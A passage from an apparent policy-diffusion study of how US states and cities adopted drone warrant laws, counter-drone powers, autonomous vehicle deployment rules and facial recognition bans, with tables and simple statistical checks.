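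Legislators from both parties voted for drone bills. Wolverton (2013) reports in *Florida Legislature Passes Flawed but Forceful Anti-drone Bill* that Florida's bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the House 117 to 0. In California, where Democrats held both chambers, the Assembly passed a warrant bill 63 to 6 in January 2014. The Tenth Amendment Center (2014), a group that campaigns for states to resist federal power, lists sponsors from both parties. Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September, and Republican governors had blocked bills in Maine and New Jersey.

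Neighboring states seem at first to have mattered. Indiana, Iowa and Wisconsin all border Illinois, and Utah borders Idaho, so four of the five states that acted in 2014 had a neighbor that had acted the year before. But so did 22 of the 41 states that had no law at the end of 2013. If five of the 41 had adopted at random, the chance that at least four of them would have come from those 22 is

[C(22, 4) × 19 + C(22, 5)] / C(41, 5) ≈ 0.22

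A pattern this strong would appear by chance more than a fifth of the time. Iowa and Wisconsin also passed much weaker rules than Illinois had, which makes it less likely that they copied their neighbor.

### The groups that wrote the bills

Several organizations offered legislators draft language for drone bills. Kansas Watchdog's *Drone Strikes* describes a rivalry between two of them, the ACLU and the Rutherford Institute, a conservative civil liberties group in Charlottesville, Virginia. The ACLU asked for a warrant requirement. The Rutherford Institute wanted courts to exclude as evidence anything a police drone had recorded, and it sent a model bill to lawmakers in all 50 states in January 2013. Its president, John Whitehead, called the ACLU's version "awful" but did not know how many states had given his own a hearing.

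The Tenth Amendment Center wrote a model *Privacy Protection Act* in two versions, one requiring a warrant and the other banning police drones. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) published its own *Draft Drone Legislation*. State officials also wanted a common text, and the Washington Times (2013) reported that the Aerospace States Association, whose members include public officials and people from industry, was drafting one to prevent conflicting rules. The ACLU noted that guidance issued by the aerospace association and the national associations of governors and state legislatures also recommended a warrant for surveillance of particular people.

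The clearest sign of copying is that state bills repeat wording from a bill in Congress. In June 2012, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the *Preserving Freedom from Unwarranted Surveillance Act of 2012*, which Congress never passed. Its central clause, which Lawfare reprinted, says that anyone acting for the federal government shall not "use a drone to gather evidence or other information" about a crime without a warrant. Florida's Freedom from Unwarranted Surveillance Act, introduced within months, applied the same nine words to law enforcement agencies, as the Tenth Amendment Center quoted it. A West Virginia bill also used Florida's title.

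Smith also found that Illinois's law resembles Florida's but adds exceptions for missing persons and for crime and crash scenes, and that Montana and Utah word their exceptions almost identically. Neither pair shares a border, and opposite parties controlled Illinois and Florida. These matches are in single clauses and general design, so they are weaker evidence than a text overlap score for whole bills. They show that drafters shared sources, but the laws differ too much in their exceptions to have come from one model bill.

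In Virginia, the only evidence that a city influenced the state is the order of events. Kayyali, an activist writing in early 2013, reported that Charlottesville had become the first city to pass a resolution for a drone moratorium and had called for a statewide one. Virginia enacted its moratorium soon afterward. The city may have persuaded the state, or the same campaigners may have worked in both places.

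### What police and the drone industry opposed

Police mainly wanted freedom to act in emergencies, so the sponsors of California's bill added exceptions for fires, hostage crises, hot pursuit, and search and rescue. Idaho's law goes further and exempts drug investigations.

States were competing for six drone test sites that the FAA was about to choose, and some industry officials warned that a privacy law would hurt a state's chances. Allie Bohm of the ACLU answered that most of the privacy bills covered police and did not affect research. She told Kansas Watchdog that the industry was trying to block the bills nationwide.

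Fear that restrictions would hurt a state's bid for an FAA drone test site may have stopped some bills. A California State Assembly analysis lists four states (Hawaii, Maryland, Nevada and North Dakota) whose 2013 drone laws only funded drone programs, generally to promote them. None of the four restricted police drones that year. North Dakota's House passed a restriction, but its Senate defeated it. In December 2013, the FAA announced the sites it had chosen. Nevada and North Dakota were among the winners, but so were Texas and Virginia, which had both passed restrictions.

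### City rules and the California study

Cities mostly regulated private drones and rarely restricted police drones. In *Local and State Drone Laws*, Holland Michel (2017) found drone rules in 133 localities across 31 states. Only six of those localities restricted government use, while half limited flights over public places such as parks and roads. Of the 114 rules with a known date, 34 date from 2015 and 58 from 2016.

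Incidents seem to have prompted some drone laws. West Hollywood, California, restricted drones three months after one hit a power line. A council member in Bethany Beach, Delaware, sponsored a rule after seeing a drone overhead at a New Year's celebration. Nationally, the only evidence of a link is that drones, accidents and local rules all became more common in the same years.

California offers a better test because many cities there faced the same state law. Li and Kim (2022), in *Managing disruptive technologies*, reviewed the municipal codes of 482 cities and found that drone rules spread rapidly from 2015. Using survival analysis, also called event history analysis, they found that a city's capacity to make policy and its motives for doing so, which included the actions of nearby cities, predicted when it adopted rules.

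Li's dissertation, *Diffusion and Management of Disruptive Technology in Cities* (2022), adds that protecting public facilities appeared to be one of those motives, and that communities of color adopted rules later than others. It also found that people in neighborhoods with more drones were on average younger, richer and whiter, so the delay may partly reflect where the drones were, as well as differences in how well city governments respond to their residents.

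Nelson's earlier study of cities in Los Angeles and Orange counties, completed in 2019, also linked the adoption of drone rules to rules in neighboring cities. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome. Cities that adopted rules had many registered drone users, little uncertainty about the issue and at least two neighbors with rules of their own.

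Neighbors thus predict city rules better than they predict state warrant laws. One likely reason is that a drone pilot turned away from one town's park can easily drive to the next town's. But nearby councils also shared sources of advice. The League of California Cities wrote a statewide drone policy, described in GovTech's *California Cities Group Adopts Policy on Drones*, and the National League of Cities' *Cities and Drones* advised councils on drafting ordinances. If councils in the same area were more likely to use this advice, they would appear to be following one another.

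### Federal control of the airspace

The FAA claims sole authority over the use of airspace, air traffic control and flight safety. It says states and cities may still regulate land use, privacy, trespass and police operations. On that view, a state can require police to get a warrant before using a drone, but federal law could preempt a city's ban on flights. Holland Michel counted more than 60 localities with limits on flights over public space, many of which probably conflicted with the FAA's position. The agency had not said what it would do about these limits, and many councils evidently passed them despite its claim.

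In 2016, Newton, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance requiring owners to register their drones with the city. It also barred flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission, and flights at any height over city property without the city's. Michael Singer, a resident who owned a drone, sued, and in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017) a federal judge struck down these rules because they conflicted with federal law. FAA rules generally kept small drones below 400 feet, so the ordinance in effect banned them without the property owner's consent, although Congress had told the FAA to bring drones into the airspace. The FAA had also reserved registration for itself. Singer had not challenged the ordinance's ban on spying, which stayed in force.

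The decision did not settle how much authority the states have. The Mercatus Center's *How State Policymakers Can Encourage Drone Delivery Services and Aviation Innovation* cites a 2020 ruling in which another federal court rejected drone operators' claim that only the federal government can regulate airspace near the ground.

### Industry lobbying against city rules

States can also overrule their own cities, and the drone industry asked them to. Yue and Wang (2023), in *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting*, tracked four drone trade associations in all 50 states from 2013 to 2019. They counted 797 local bans, many more than Holland Michel did, partly because they included every city and town in any county with a ban.

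The associations hired more lobbyists in state capitals as local bans multiplied. They responded most strongly in states that voted more Republican than the places with bans, and in states that had already overruled cities on e-cigarettes or the sharing economy. States with more of these lobbyists were more likely to overrule local drone rules, and 16 states had done so by 2019. Utah took away all local authority over private drones in 2017, while Florida let cities keep rules against nuisances and voyeurism.

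The associations' campaign contributions and their success in other states also predicted whether a state overruled its cities. The number of local bans did not predict this once the model included lobbyists, and neither did the political gap between a state and its cities. These results suggest that industry networks helped preemption spread from state to state.

Yue and Wang reweighted their data to try to identify causal effects. To study why associations hired lobbyists, they used the share of windy days in each state. Wind causes crashes, and crashes prompt bans, but wind gives associations no other reason to hire lobbyists. To study the lobbyists' effect, they used the number of model aircraft events. That choice is less convincing because hobbyists may press legislators to overrule cities without lobbyists' help. Even so, this is stronger evidence than the dates and anecdotes available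 for lobbying on the warrant laws.

### Armed drones, no-fly zones and counter-drone powers

Limits on armed drones began as part of the privacy campaign. In March 2013, *Drone Legislation* (Bohm, 2013) found weapons bans in bills from seven states, and the Rutherford Institute promoted its model bill as protection against "weaponized" police drones. In 2014, Wisconsin made it a felony to possess an armed drone. In 2015, North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones. The bill's sponsor had proposed banning all weapons, but legislators narrowed it after police lobbied them, so the law did not ban devices such as stun guns and pepper spray.

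By the end of 2016, 31 states had passed drone laws, and some had barred flights over critical infrastructure. A much larger group of no-fly and security laws came in 2026. In *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy*, Klein and Williams (2026) counted 23 states that had enacted drone laws by June. Tennessee banned drones within 400 feet of ticketed events, Wisconsin restricted flights over schools and infrastructure, and Maine set penalties for flying over prisons. Cities and states that set such zones could face the same kind of challenge Newton did.

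Other laws bar public agencies from buying foreign-made drones. Klein and Williams link these laws to the Federal Communications Commission's 2025 blacklist of foreign drones and parts. New Hampshire's law refers to that list, and Tennessee's bars purchases from "foreign adversary companies". But a 2021 Florida law had already limited the state's agencies to approved manufacturers, so the blacklist can only have sped up an existing trend.

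Federal action had a more direct effect on counter-drone laws. Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally disable a threatening drone. The Safer Skies Act then extended that power to trained state and local police. Within about six months, South Dakota and Idaho had authorized officers to stop drones near prisons and other sensitive sites, and Georgia and Alabama had passed laws on drones near prisons. Indiana made its law explicitly conditional on federal authority, which is better evidence of federal influence than timing alone.

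Among the types of drone law counted separately, warrant laws spread fastest, reaching nine states in their first year. Laws overruling cities had reached seven states by early 2017. Counter-drone laws may have spread as fast as warrant laws, but this is unclear because the 2026 total of 23 states combines several kinds of law.

States had other reasons to act in 2026. Several were about to host World Cup matches or celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary, and 11 of them and Washington, D.C., received $250 million in federal money for drone defense. The new powers, the money and the events arrived within months of each other, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. The effect of party control is equally hard to judge. All five states whose counter-drone laws Klein and Williams describe had unified Republican governments, but these are examples, not a full list.

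## Autonomous vehicle laws in American states

In 2011, Google was testing self-driving cars, but no state had a law on them. The company hired a lobbyist in Nevada, and that June the state ordered its Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for testing and licensing the cars. A Democratic legislature passed the law, and a Republican governor, Brian Sandoval, signed it. This first autonomous vehicle law began with a company seeking permission, unlike the drone warrant laws, which civil liberties groups initiated to limit the police.

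In 2012, Florida and California passed laws authorizing autonomous vehicles. Most of the laws since then also authorize them. Bills to restrict them, usually by requiring a human driver on board, have mostly failed.

### From one state to 26

State laws mostly concern vehicles at Levels 4 and 5 on the driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set limits, such as one city or fair weather, and a Level 5 vehicle could drive itself anywhere. A state may allow only testing, or it may allow deployment, in which companies run the vehicles as a business.

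The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, keeps a table of state laws on autonomous vehicles. Its *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) lists them as of July 2026.

| Rule | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 26 | Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana (commercial vehicles only), Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, West Virginia |
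| Deployment for one narrow use | 2 | Michigan (on-demand ride networks), Virginia (trucks that shield road workers) |
| Testing only | 8 | Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio, Vermont, Washington |
| No specific rule | 14 | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |

*States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also counts 26 full deployment states as of April 2026. Other totals depend on the definition. IIHS finds rules of some kind in 36 states, but *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, by Tenley Smith (2026), a researcher for Connecticut's legislature, counts 38 with insurance requirements.

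Laws of any kind spread faster than permission to deploy. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a count of 29 states with some autonomous vehicle law by March 2020. If every state without a law had the same chance of passing one each year, reaching 29 of 50 in nine years would take a yearly chance of

1 − (21/50)^(1/9) ≈ 0.09

For 26 states to allow deployment within 15 years, each state would need a 4.8 percent chance of doing so in any given year, close to the 5 percent that DellaVigna and Kim found for state policies in general.

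The spread has also slowed. *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), a RealClearPolicy article by Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, named Kentucky as the twenty-fifth state with a deployment law in April 2024. Two years later the total was 26. The counts come from different organizations and may not include exactly the same laws, but few states can have been added.

Some early adopters loosened their rules as the technology improved. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists a 2012 Florida law that required a person in the driver's seat and $5 million of insurance for testing, and a 2019 Florida law that required no driver and $1 million of insurance for fully autonomous vehicles. By July 2026, only five states still required a licensed driver in every test vehicle (Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Vermont). Arkansas and Kansas allow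 deployment but generally require a driver for the first 6 and 12 months, respectively.

### Party control and neighboring states

Republican-voting states are much more likely to allow deployment of autonomous vehicles. Of the 25 states that voted for Donald Trump in 2020, 18 allow it, compared with eight of the 25 that voted for Joe Biden. A gap this large in either direction would appear by chance about 1 time in 100. Both California and Texas allow deployment, though, and Farrah described the laws as a trend that brings "red and blue states together".

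By contrast, *Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (2024) found no statistically significant link between a state's political leaning and whether its legislation had passed or made a human backup driver optional. The paper covered the legislation of 48 states as it stood at the end of 2023, and concluded that the issue was bipartisan.

The difference may come partly from what they counted, which included failed and pending bills. They also split 48 states into several categories, so only a very large gap would have been significant. They then trained ten machine learning models to predict which states made the driver optional. The models predicted poorly, but the best one associated an optional driver with fewer Democratic electoral votes per person, lower population density and more road deaths per person. The first association fits the partisan gap in the 2026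 table.

Adopters also cluster geographically. The contiguous United States has 105 pairs of bordering states, and in 41 of them, or 39 percent, one state allows deployment and the other doesn't. Among all pairs of these 48 states, the figure is 51 percent. Geary's C, the clustering statistic that DellaVigna and Kim used, is therefore about 0.77, and only about 1 in 100 random arrangements would cluster this much. Twelve of the 16 southern states allow deployment but only two of the nine northeastern ones do, so the clustering could reflect neighbors' influence, shared politics, or both.

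### Learning from other states, or competing with them

Robles and Mallinson (2024), in *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (*State and Local Government Review*), tried to identify the mechanism by combining interviews with a dyadic analysis of early adoptions. The dyadic analysis examines when one state in a pair moved toward the other's policy. At the start of 2012, for instance, only Nevada had a law, so there were 49 pairs in which another state could move toward Nevada's policy. Florida's and California's laws that year would count as moves in two of those pairs.

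According to Penn State's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award*, income per person, ideology and economic uncertainty influenced adoption. Robles and Mallinson also conducted 13 interviews with officials from 12 states, including chief information officers. Because the vehicles cross state lines, state transportation departments often develop policies together. Officials learned from private companies and, through intergovernmental organizations, from one another. Robles and Mallinson concluded that learning, rather than competition between states, was the main driver of early adoption.

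The interviews are important to this conclusion because a dyadic model shows only that two states have become more alike, which could happen through either learning or competition. But the people interviewed may have seen more of the learning, since staff in a transportation department exchange information with other departments, while governors and legislators are more likely to be the ones trying to attract companies. Learning is also hard to separate from lobbying if officials learn about the technology from the companies that want the law. Mallinson and Jansa cite the study as an example of research on a policy that is still spreading, so its findings could change as more states act.

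Some governors did compete. In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed Uber, which moved the cars there. In a 2015 executive order, he had already invited companies to test in the state. Area Development's *Which Government Policies Will Drive the AV Sector Forward?* (2019) advised companies choosing a location to check whether a state's policies allowed wide use of autonomous technology or added burdens such as extra permits.

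California required permits, $5 million of insurance and regular reports, even though it was the center of autonomous vehicle development and risked losing companies to states with weaker rules. Its concentration of engineers and technology companies may have let it demand more than a state trying to attract its first test site could.

### The same permission on different terms

A policy can spread without the laws becoming more alike, because a legislature can copy the basic decision and write the details itself. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues examined this in *The Future of AI Is in the States* (2023), using a national database of autonomous vehicle laws passed between 2010 and 2023. They compared the laws on six topics: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and the privacy of vehicle data.

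Eighteen states had passed laws allowing autonomous vehicles to be tested on public roads, but with different conditions. Colorado required technology that let a human driver take control at any time. Florida exempted operators of autonomous vehicles from its ban on using wireless devices while driving, but California kept restrictions on such devices.

Only five states had laws on the privacy of vehicle data (California, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania), and those in Michigan and Nevada did not specifically mention autonomous vehicles. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that few states had such laws because privacy rules take more time and expertise to write, states have different priorities, and new rules could conflict with existing privacy law. They do not test these explanations. Another possibility is that developers need permission to drive but have little reason to ask for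 privacy rules.

The database also overstates how many states have regulated autonomous vehicles, because it counts laws that have little to do with them. Its commercial laws include an Indiana law on fuel taxes and a Connecticut law that lets officials enter private property to restore rail or transit service.

Farrah argues that the deployment laws are more alike than this suggests. He says they generally require a vehicle to obey traffic law, carry insurance and be able to reach a "minimum risk condition", meaning it can take itself safely out of traffic if something goes wrong. They also require companies to give police a plan for dealing with the vehicles.

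State laws have converged on allowing driverless operation, the permission companies most need to operate across state lines, but much less on other terms. In the IIHS table, 23 of the 26 states that allow deployment let at least some vehicles operate without a driver on board from the start. Insurance rules vary widely among the 26. Thirteen require the same coverage for deployed vehicles as for ordinary ones, California, Nevada and New Mexico require at least $5 million, and Colorado and Montana do not address insurance.

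### Company bills and the uniform act

Some of this similarity comes from shared drafts. In 2016, Michigan passed bills, backed by General Motors, that let car manufacturers run on-demand networks of autonomous vehicles. General Motors then promoted similar bills in other states, but technology companies objected that the bills favored established carmakers. Ten years later, Michigan is the only state in the IIHS table with a deployment rule limited to such networks.

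Two laws from 2019 also seem to have a common source. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* lists an Alabama law and a Louisiana law that both dealt with remote operation, allowed the operator to be outside the vehicle and required $2 million of insurance. The two states do not share a border. Matching terms are weaker evidence than matching text, but both legislatures are unlikely to have chosen all of these terms independently in the same year.

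The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states to draft model laws, approved its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* in 2019. The act would make a company that vouches for an automated vehicle legally responsible as its driver. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report that still recommended that states adopt the act, but no state appears to have done so.

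| Draft | Main promoter | States with a law in that form |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand networks run by manufacturers | General Motors | 1 (Michigan) |
| Remotely operated commercial vehicles, with $2 million of insurance | Unknown | 2 (Alabama and Louisiana) |
| Uniform act | Uniform Law Commission | None known |

These results don't fit the finding by Hansen and colleagues that states are more likely to adopt policies that have a model bill. Timing may explain the uniform act's failure. Within a year of its approval, 29 states already had their own laws, which they would have had to rewrite to gain uniformity. Companies also had little reason to lobby for a new legal framework in states that already let them operate.

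### State control over city rules

State laws that authorized autonomous vehicles usually also barred cities from regulating them. *Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* reports that the laws generally stop cities and other local bodies from prohibiting the vehicles or imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on them. MultiState's *Autonomous Vehicles* gives an older, undated count of 14 states that had preempted local rules.

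Cities passed hundreds of drone bans before the industry persuaded 16 states to overrule them. Developers of autonomous vehicles had fewer local rules to overturn, because most cities had none when their state acted. Local officials had to take their objections to state agencies. In August 2023, for example, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite opposition from city officials.

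Local control has since become an issue in debates over new laws. In Virginia, where a legislative work group has been drafting rules, Arlington County's board chair said in November 2026 that the county wanted a say in them. All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Arlington had no representative on the work group.

### The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco

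On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that the safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona eight days after the crash, and the company soon closed its program there.

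Other companies kept testing in the state, and Waymo began a commercial ride service near Phoenix that December. Ducey signed his second executive order on the vehicles, which allowed them to operate with no one inside, on March 1. That was more than two weeks before the crash, although MultiState links the order to it. California also went ahead with rules allowing driverless testing from April 2.

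Legislatures in other states did not turn against the technology either. The next year, Florida stopped requiring a human driver in fully autonomous vehicles, North Dakota allowed driverless operation, and Alabama and Louisiana passed their laws on remotely operated vehicles. The crash may have had more influence in Congress, where a national bill failed in 2018 because of safety concerns, leaving the states in charge.

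Regulators responded more strongly to a Cruise collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it said the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

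California's legislature made a smaller change in 2024, passing a law that lets police, from July 2026, send notices to companies when their driverless vehicles break traffic laws. A bill to give cities more power over robotaxis failed. Kentucky passed its deployment law six months after the collision, and IIHS's *Autonomous vehicle laws* (2024) shows that Alabama's took effect a year after the collision.

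In both cases, officials acted against one company but largely kept the law that let its competitors operate. California's permit system made this easier because the DMV could stop Cruise without a new law, so legislators had less reason to write one.

Texas tightened its rules in 2025, when its Republican legislature required companies to get state authorization before running driverless commercial services. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on the law alongside two incidents from spring 2026, in which Waymo cars tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and drove into floodwater. Those incidents could not have caused the law, which passed the year before.

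### Human operator bills and the unions

The main attempt to restrict autonomous vehicles has come from labor unions, especially the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which represents truck drivers. The unions want laws that require a human operator on board, which supporters say would protect jobs and public safety. Developers object that the requirement would remove most of the savings from automation. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) describes the industry's case that driverless trucks can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers.

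In the 48-state study, bills that made a human driver optional had mostly passed, while bills that required one had mostly failed, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Governors vetoed some of the bills that came closest to becoming law. California's legislature voted by wide margins in 2023 to require a trained operator in heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the DMV already had enough authority. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed one in 2025.

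Newsom and Polis are both Democrats, and in each case Democratic majorities had passed the bill. Democratic control of the legislature and governorship was therefore not enough to enact a restriction when the governor worried about losing investment. Kentucky split along expected party lines. Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, vetoed the 2024 deployment bill, and the Republican legislature overrode him.

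Unions have had more success stopping bills that would authorize the vehicles. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported in May that labor groups had helped block such bills in at least eight states that year. The four it names (New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland) all had unified Democratic governments. A Teamsters spokesman, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026), said the union would fight any bill without human operator requirements and local control.

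Union strength may also explain part of the partisan gap in deployment laws. Right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that require workers to pay union fees, are a rough sign that a state's unions are weak. The table sorts the states by whether they have such a law and by how they voted in 2020.

| States allowing deployment in July 2026 | Right-to-work law | No right-to-work law |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for Trump | 17 of 21 | 1 of 4 |
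| Voted for Biden | 3 of 5 | 5 of 20 |

In both political groups, a quarter of the states without a right-to-work law allow deployment, compared with most of the states that have one. This is only suggestive, because two of the four combinations of politics and right-to-work status contain only a handful of states, and right-to-work states also tend to be more rural and southern. But it fits the reports of unions blocking bills, and it would explain why Montana, Ohio and Missouri have not all followed other Republican-voting states.

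### Trucks and the next set of bills

In California, the dispute moved from the legislature to state regulators and then to the courts. The state had long kept heavy autonomous trucks off its public roads, but in 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let companies apply to test and deploy them. Teamsters California sued in August. The union claims the rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work (Bonk 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). The DMV had already begun to issue test permits, and the developers Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive them (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

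The lawsuit also creates a problem for Newsom's successor, which *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes as a choice between labor's concerns and a priority of the technology industry. A governor more sympathetic to the unions could sign an operator bill that Newsom would have vetoed, even if the same party stayed in power.

Virginia and Illinois may act next. Virginia's work group voted in August 2026 to recommend a phased pilot program, with commercial operators running vehicles under DMV supervision. Malevska (2026) reported in October, in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*, that Illinois lawmakers could return to a bill that would allow testing and study how the vehicles might serve public transit. Both proposals start with limited trials, as Nevada's law did in 2011, even though companies already run driverless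 services in other states.

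## Bans and limits on facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a string of numbers and looks for similar strings in a database of known faces. Police mostly use it to identify someone in a security camera picture, and it gives them a ranked list of possible matches. Many local departments already used the technology by May 2019, when San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using it.

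About 20 other local governments passed bans, most within roughly two years. State legislatures have mostly preferred conditions on use, such as warrant requirements, and at least 15 had passed some by 2026.

### Where the city bans spread

The table combines a timeline from Vice with a list from the digital rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation).

| Period | California | Massachusetts | Elsewhere |
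|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2019 | San Francisco, Oakland | Somerville | None |
| August–December 2019 | Alameda, Berkeley | Brookline, Northampton | None |
| January–August 2020 | Santa Cruz | Boston, Cambridge, Springfield | Jackson (Mississippi), Portland (Maine) |
| September–December 2020 | None | None | Madison (Wisconsin), New Orleans, Pittsburgh, Portland (Oregon) |
| 2021 | None | None | Minneapolis, King County (Washington) |

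Eleven of these 19 places are in California or Massachusetts, including the first seven. Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda lie across the bay from San Francisco, and Somerville, Cambridge and Brookline all border Boston. The eight bans elsewhere are in eight different states, so none of them started a cluster.

Nearby councils may have copied one another, as California cities seem to have done with drone rules. But they also shared campaigners. The ACLU of Northern California says in *Fighting Local Surveillance* (2020) that the ACLU led the effort in San Francisco. The ACLU of Massachusetts campaigned for a statewide moratorium, citing its own poll in which 84 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans supported one. Competition is a less likely explanation, because a city that gives up facial recognition doesn't drive away customers or employers.

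The bans also differ in strength. Pittsburgh's has loopholes that led one council member to call it "irrelevant", and Madison's has large exceptions for police. Portland, Oregon, went further than any other city and also barred many private businesses from using the technology.

### The ACLU's two texts

The ACLU offers councils one text that requires oversight of surveillance and another that bans facial recognition. The oversight text, the *CCOPS Model Bill* (Community Control Over Police Surveillance, 2024), requires a city agency to get the council's approval before it seeks money for a surveillance technology, acquires it or uses it in a new way. At least 21 days before a public hearing, the agency must publish a report on the technology's likely effects and a policy for its use. The council may approve the technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs and it won't burden any one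 group more than others.

For technology already in use, the agency must start the same process within 120 days. If the council hasn't approved the technology within 180 days after the agency submits its documents, the agency must stop using it. Agencies also report every year on what they did, and anyone may sue over a violation. The bill lists facial recognition as a covered technology, but a council could approve it.

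The ACLU's *Instructions for Turning CCOPS Model Bill into CCOPS + Facial Recognition Ban* (2020) supply an optional ban clause to insert near the start of the model bill, along with a separate addition on military equipment. ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* has a longer ban that a council can pass as a standalone law. The table compares this longer ban with the ordinance New Orleans passed in December 2020, as reported in The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

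| Provision | ACLU of Northern California template | New Orleans ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Obtain, retain, access or use | The same four, plus "possess" and "sell" |
| Technologies | Facial recognition | Facial recognition, software that tracks people by traits such as clothing, predictive policing, and devices that imitate cell towers |
| Results of other agencies' searches | Banned, but a department that receives some by accident may avoid a violation by reporting it to the council within seven days | Banned, but the city may use evidence if no city official requested it or knew of the search |
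| Enforcement | Anyone may sue, and the evidence is inadmissible | Unclear when the council passed it |

The four shared verbs appear in the same order, which suggests a common source. But the New Orleans council kept the bans and dropped most of the oversight. The first draft, which a council member wrote with the local group Eye on Surveillance, had required approval and regular reports for the city's whole surveillance system.

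The ACLU also seems to have taken wording from cities. Its template, part of a toolkit dated May 2020, cites San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley as precedents. Berkeley's ordinance, as quoted by EFF, had already made it a violation to "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" facial recognition. The ACLU had worked on some of the early bans, so its staff may have helped write the language they later turned into a template.

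The definition of face surveillance has lasted especially well. Boston's ordinance and a model bill from EFF both describe it as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual". A bill for a statewide ban, introduced in the Minnesota House in February 2026, repeats most of this but omits "or verifying", which would probably exempt uses such as unlocking a phone.

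Only a few cities passed bans after the ACLU published its model clause in August 2020, so having a ready-made text did not keep the bans spreading. Cities have kept passing oversight laws for longer. New York City became the fourteenth city with one in 2020, and Urbana, Illinois, passed a law requiring council approval for new police technology in August 2026, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. These laws are probably easier to pass because a council can adopt one without deciding whether police should lose a particular tool. They also have support on the right, since the Tenth Amendment Center contributed to the ACLU's model oversight law.

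### Minneapolis and the protests of 2020

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. Minneapolis campaigners had been seeking a broader law on surveillance and military equipment. They narrowed their demand to a ban on facial recognition, which many people feared police were using to identify protesters. The city council passed the ban unanimously in February 2021. Smart Cities Dive reports that it voted without discussion, after receiving 31 letters of support.

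Munira Mohammed, who worked on the campaign on behalf of the ACLU of Minnesota, told Vice that nobody could know how the original proposal would have fared without the killing and the protests. But she thought the ban "would have been a harder argument to make" to the city's average middle-aged white resident. Her account is direct evidence that an incident changed the odds of passage, though she supported the ban.

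The protests did not speed up adoption nationally. Seven cities passed bans in the last eight months of 2019, and 11 did so in the next 14 months, about the same rate. But the first bans outside California and Massachusetts came in August 2020, and every later ban in the table was also outside those two states. The protests may have made bans possible in new places, but a campaign that had already succeeded in two states might have reached others anyway.

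In June 2020, IBM said it would stop offering facial recognition, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling it to police. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020) notes that technology companies had until recently lobbied hard against bans. Their withdrawal may have weakened the opposition, but it came so soon after the protests began that its effect is hard to separate from that of the protests. Police could still buy from other suppliers, including Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos taken from public websites.

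The protests also affected state law. Massachusetts legislators put facial recognition rules in a police reform bill that year, and Governor Charlie Baker, a Republican, tried to remove them. The ACLU of Massachusetts urged the Democratic legislature to keep them, and the state eventually required a court order for most searches.
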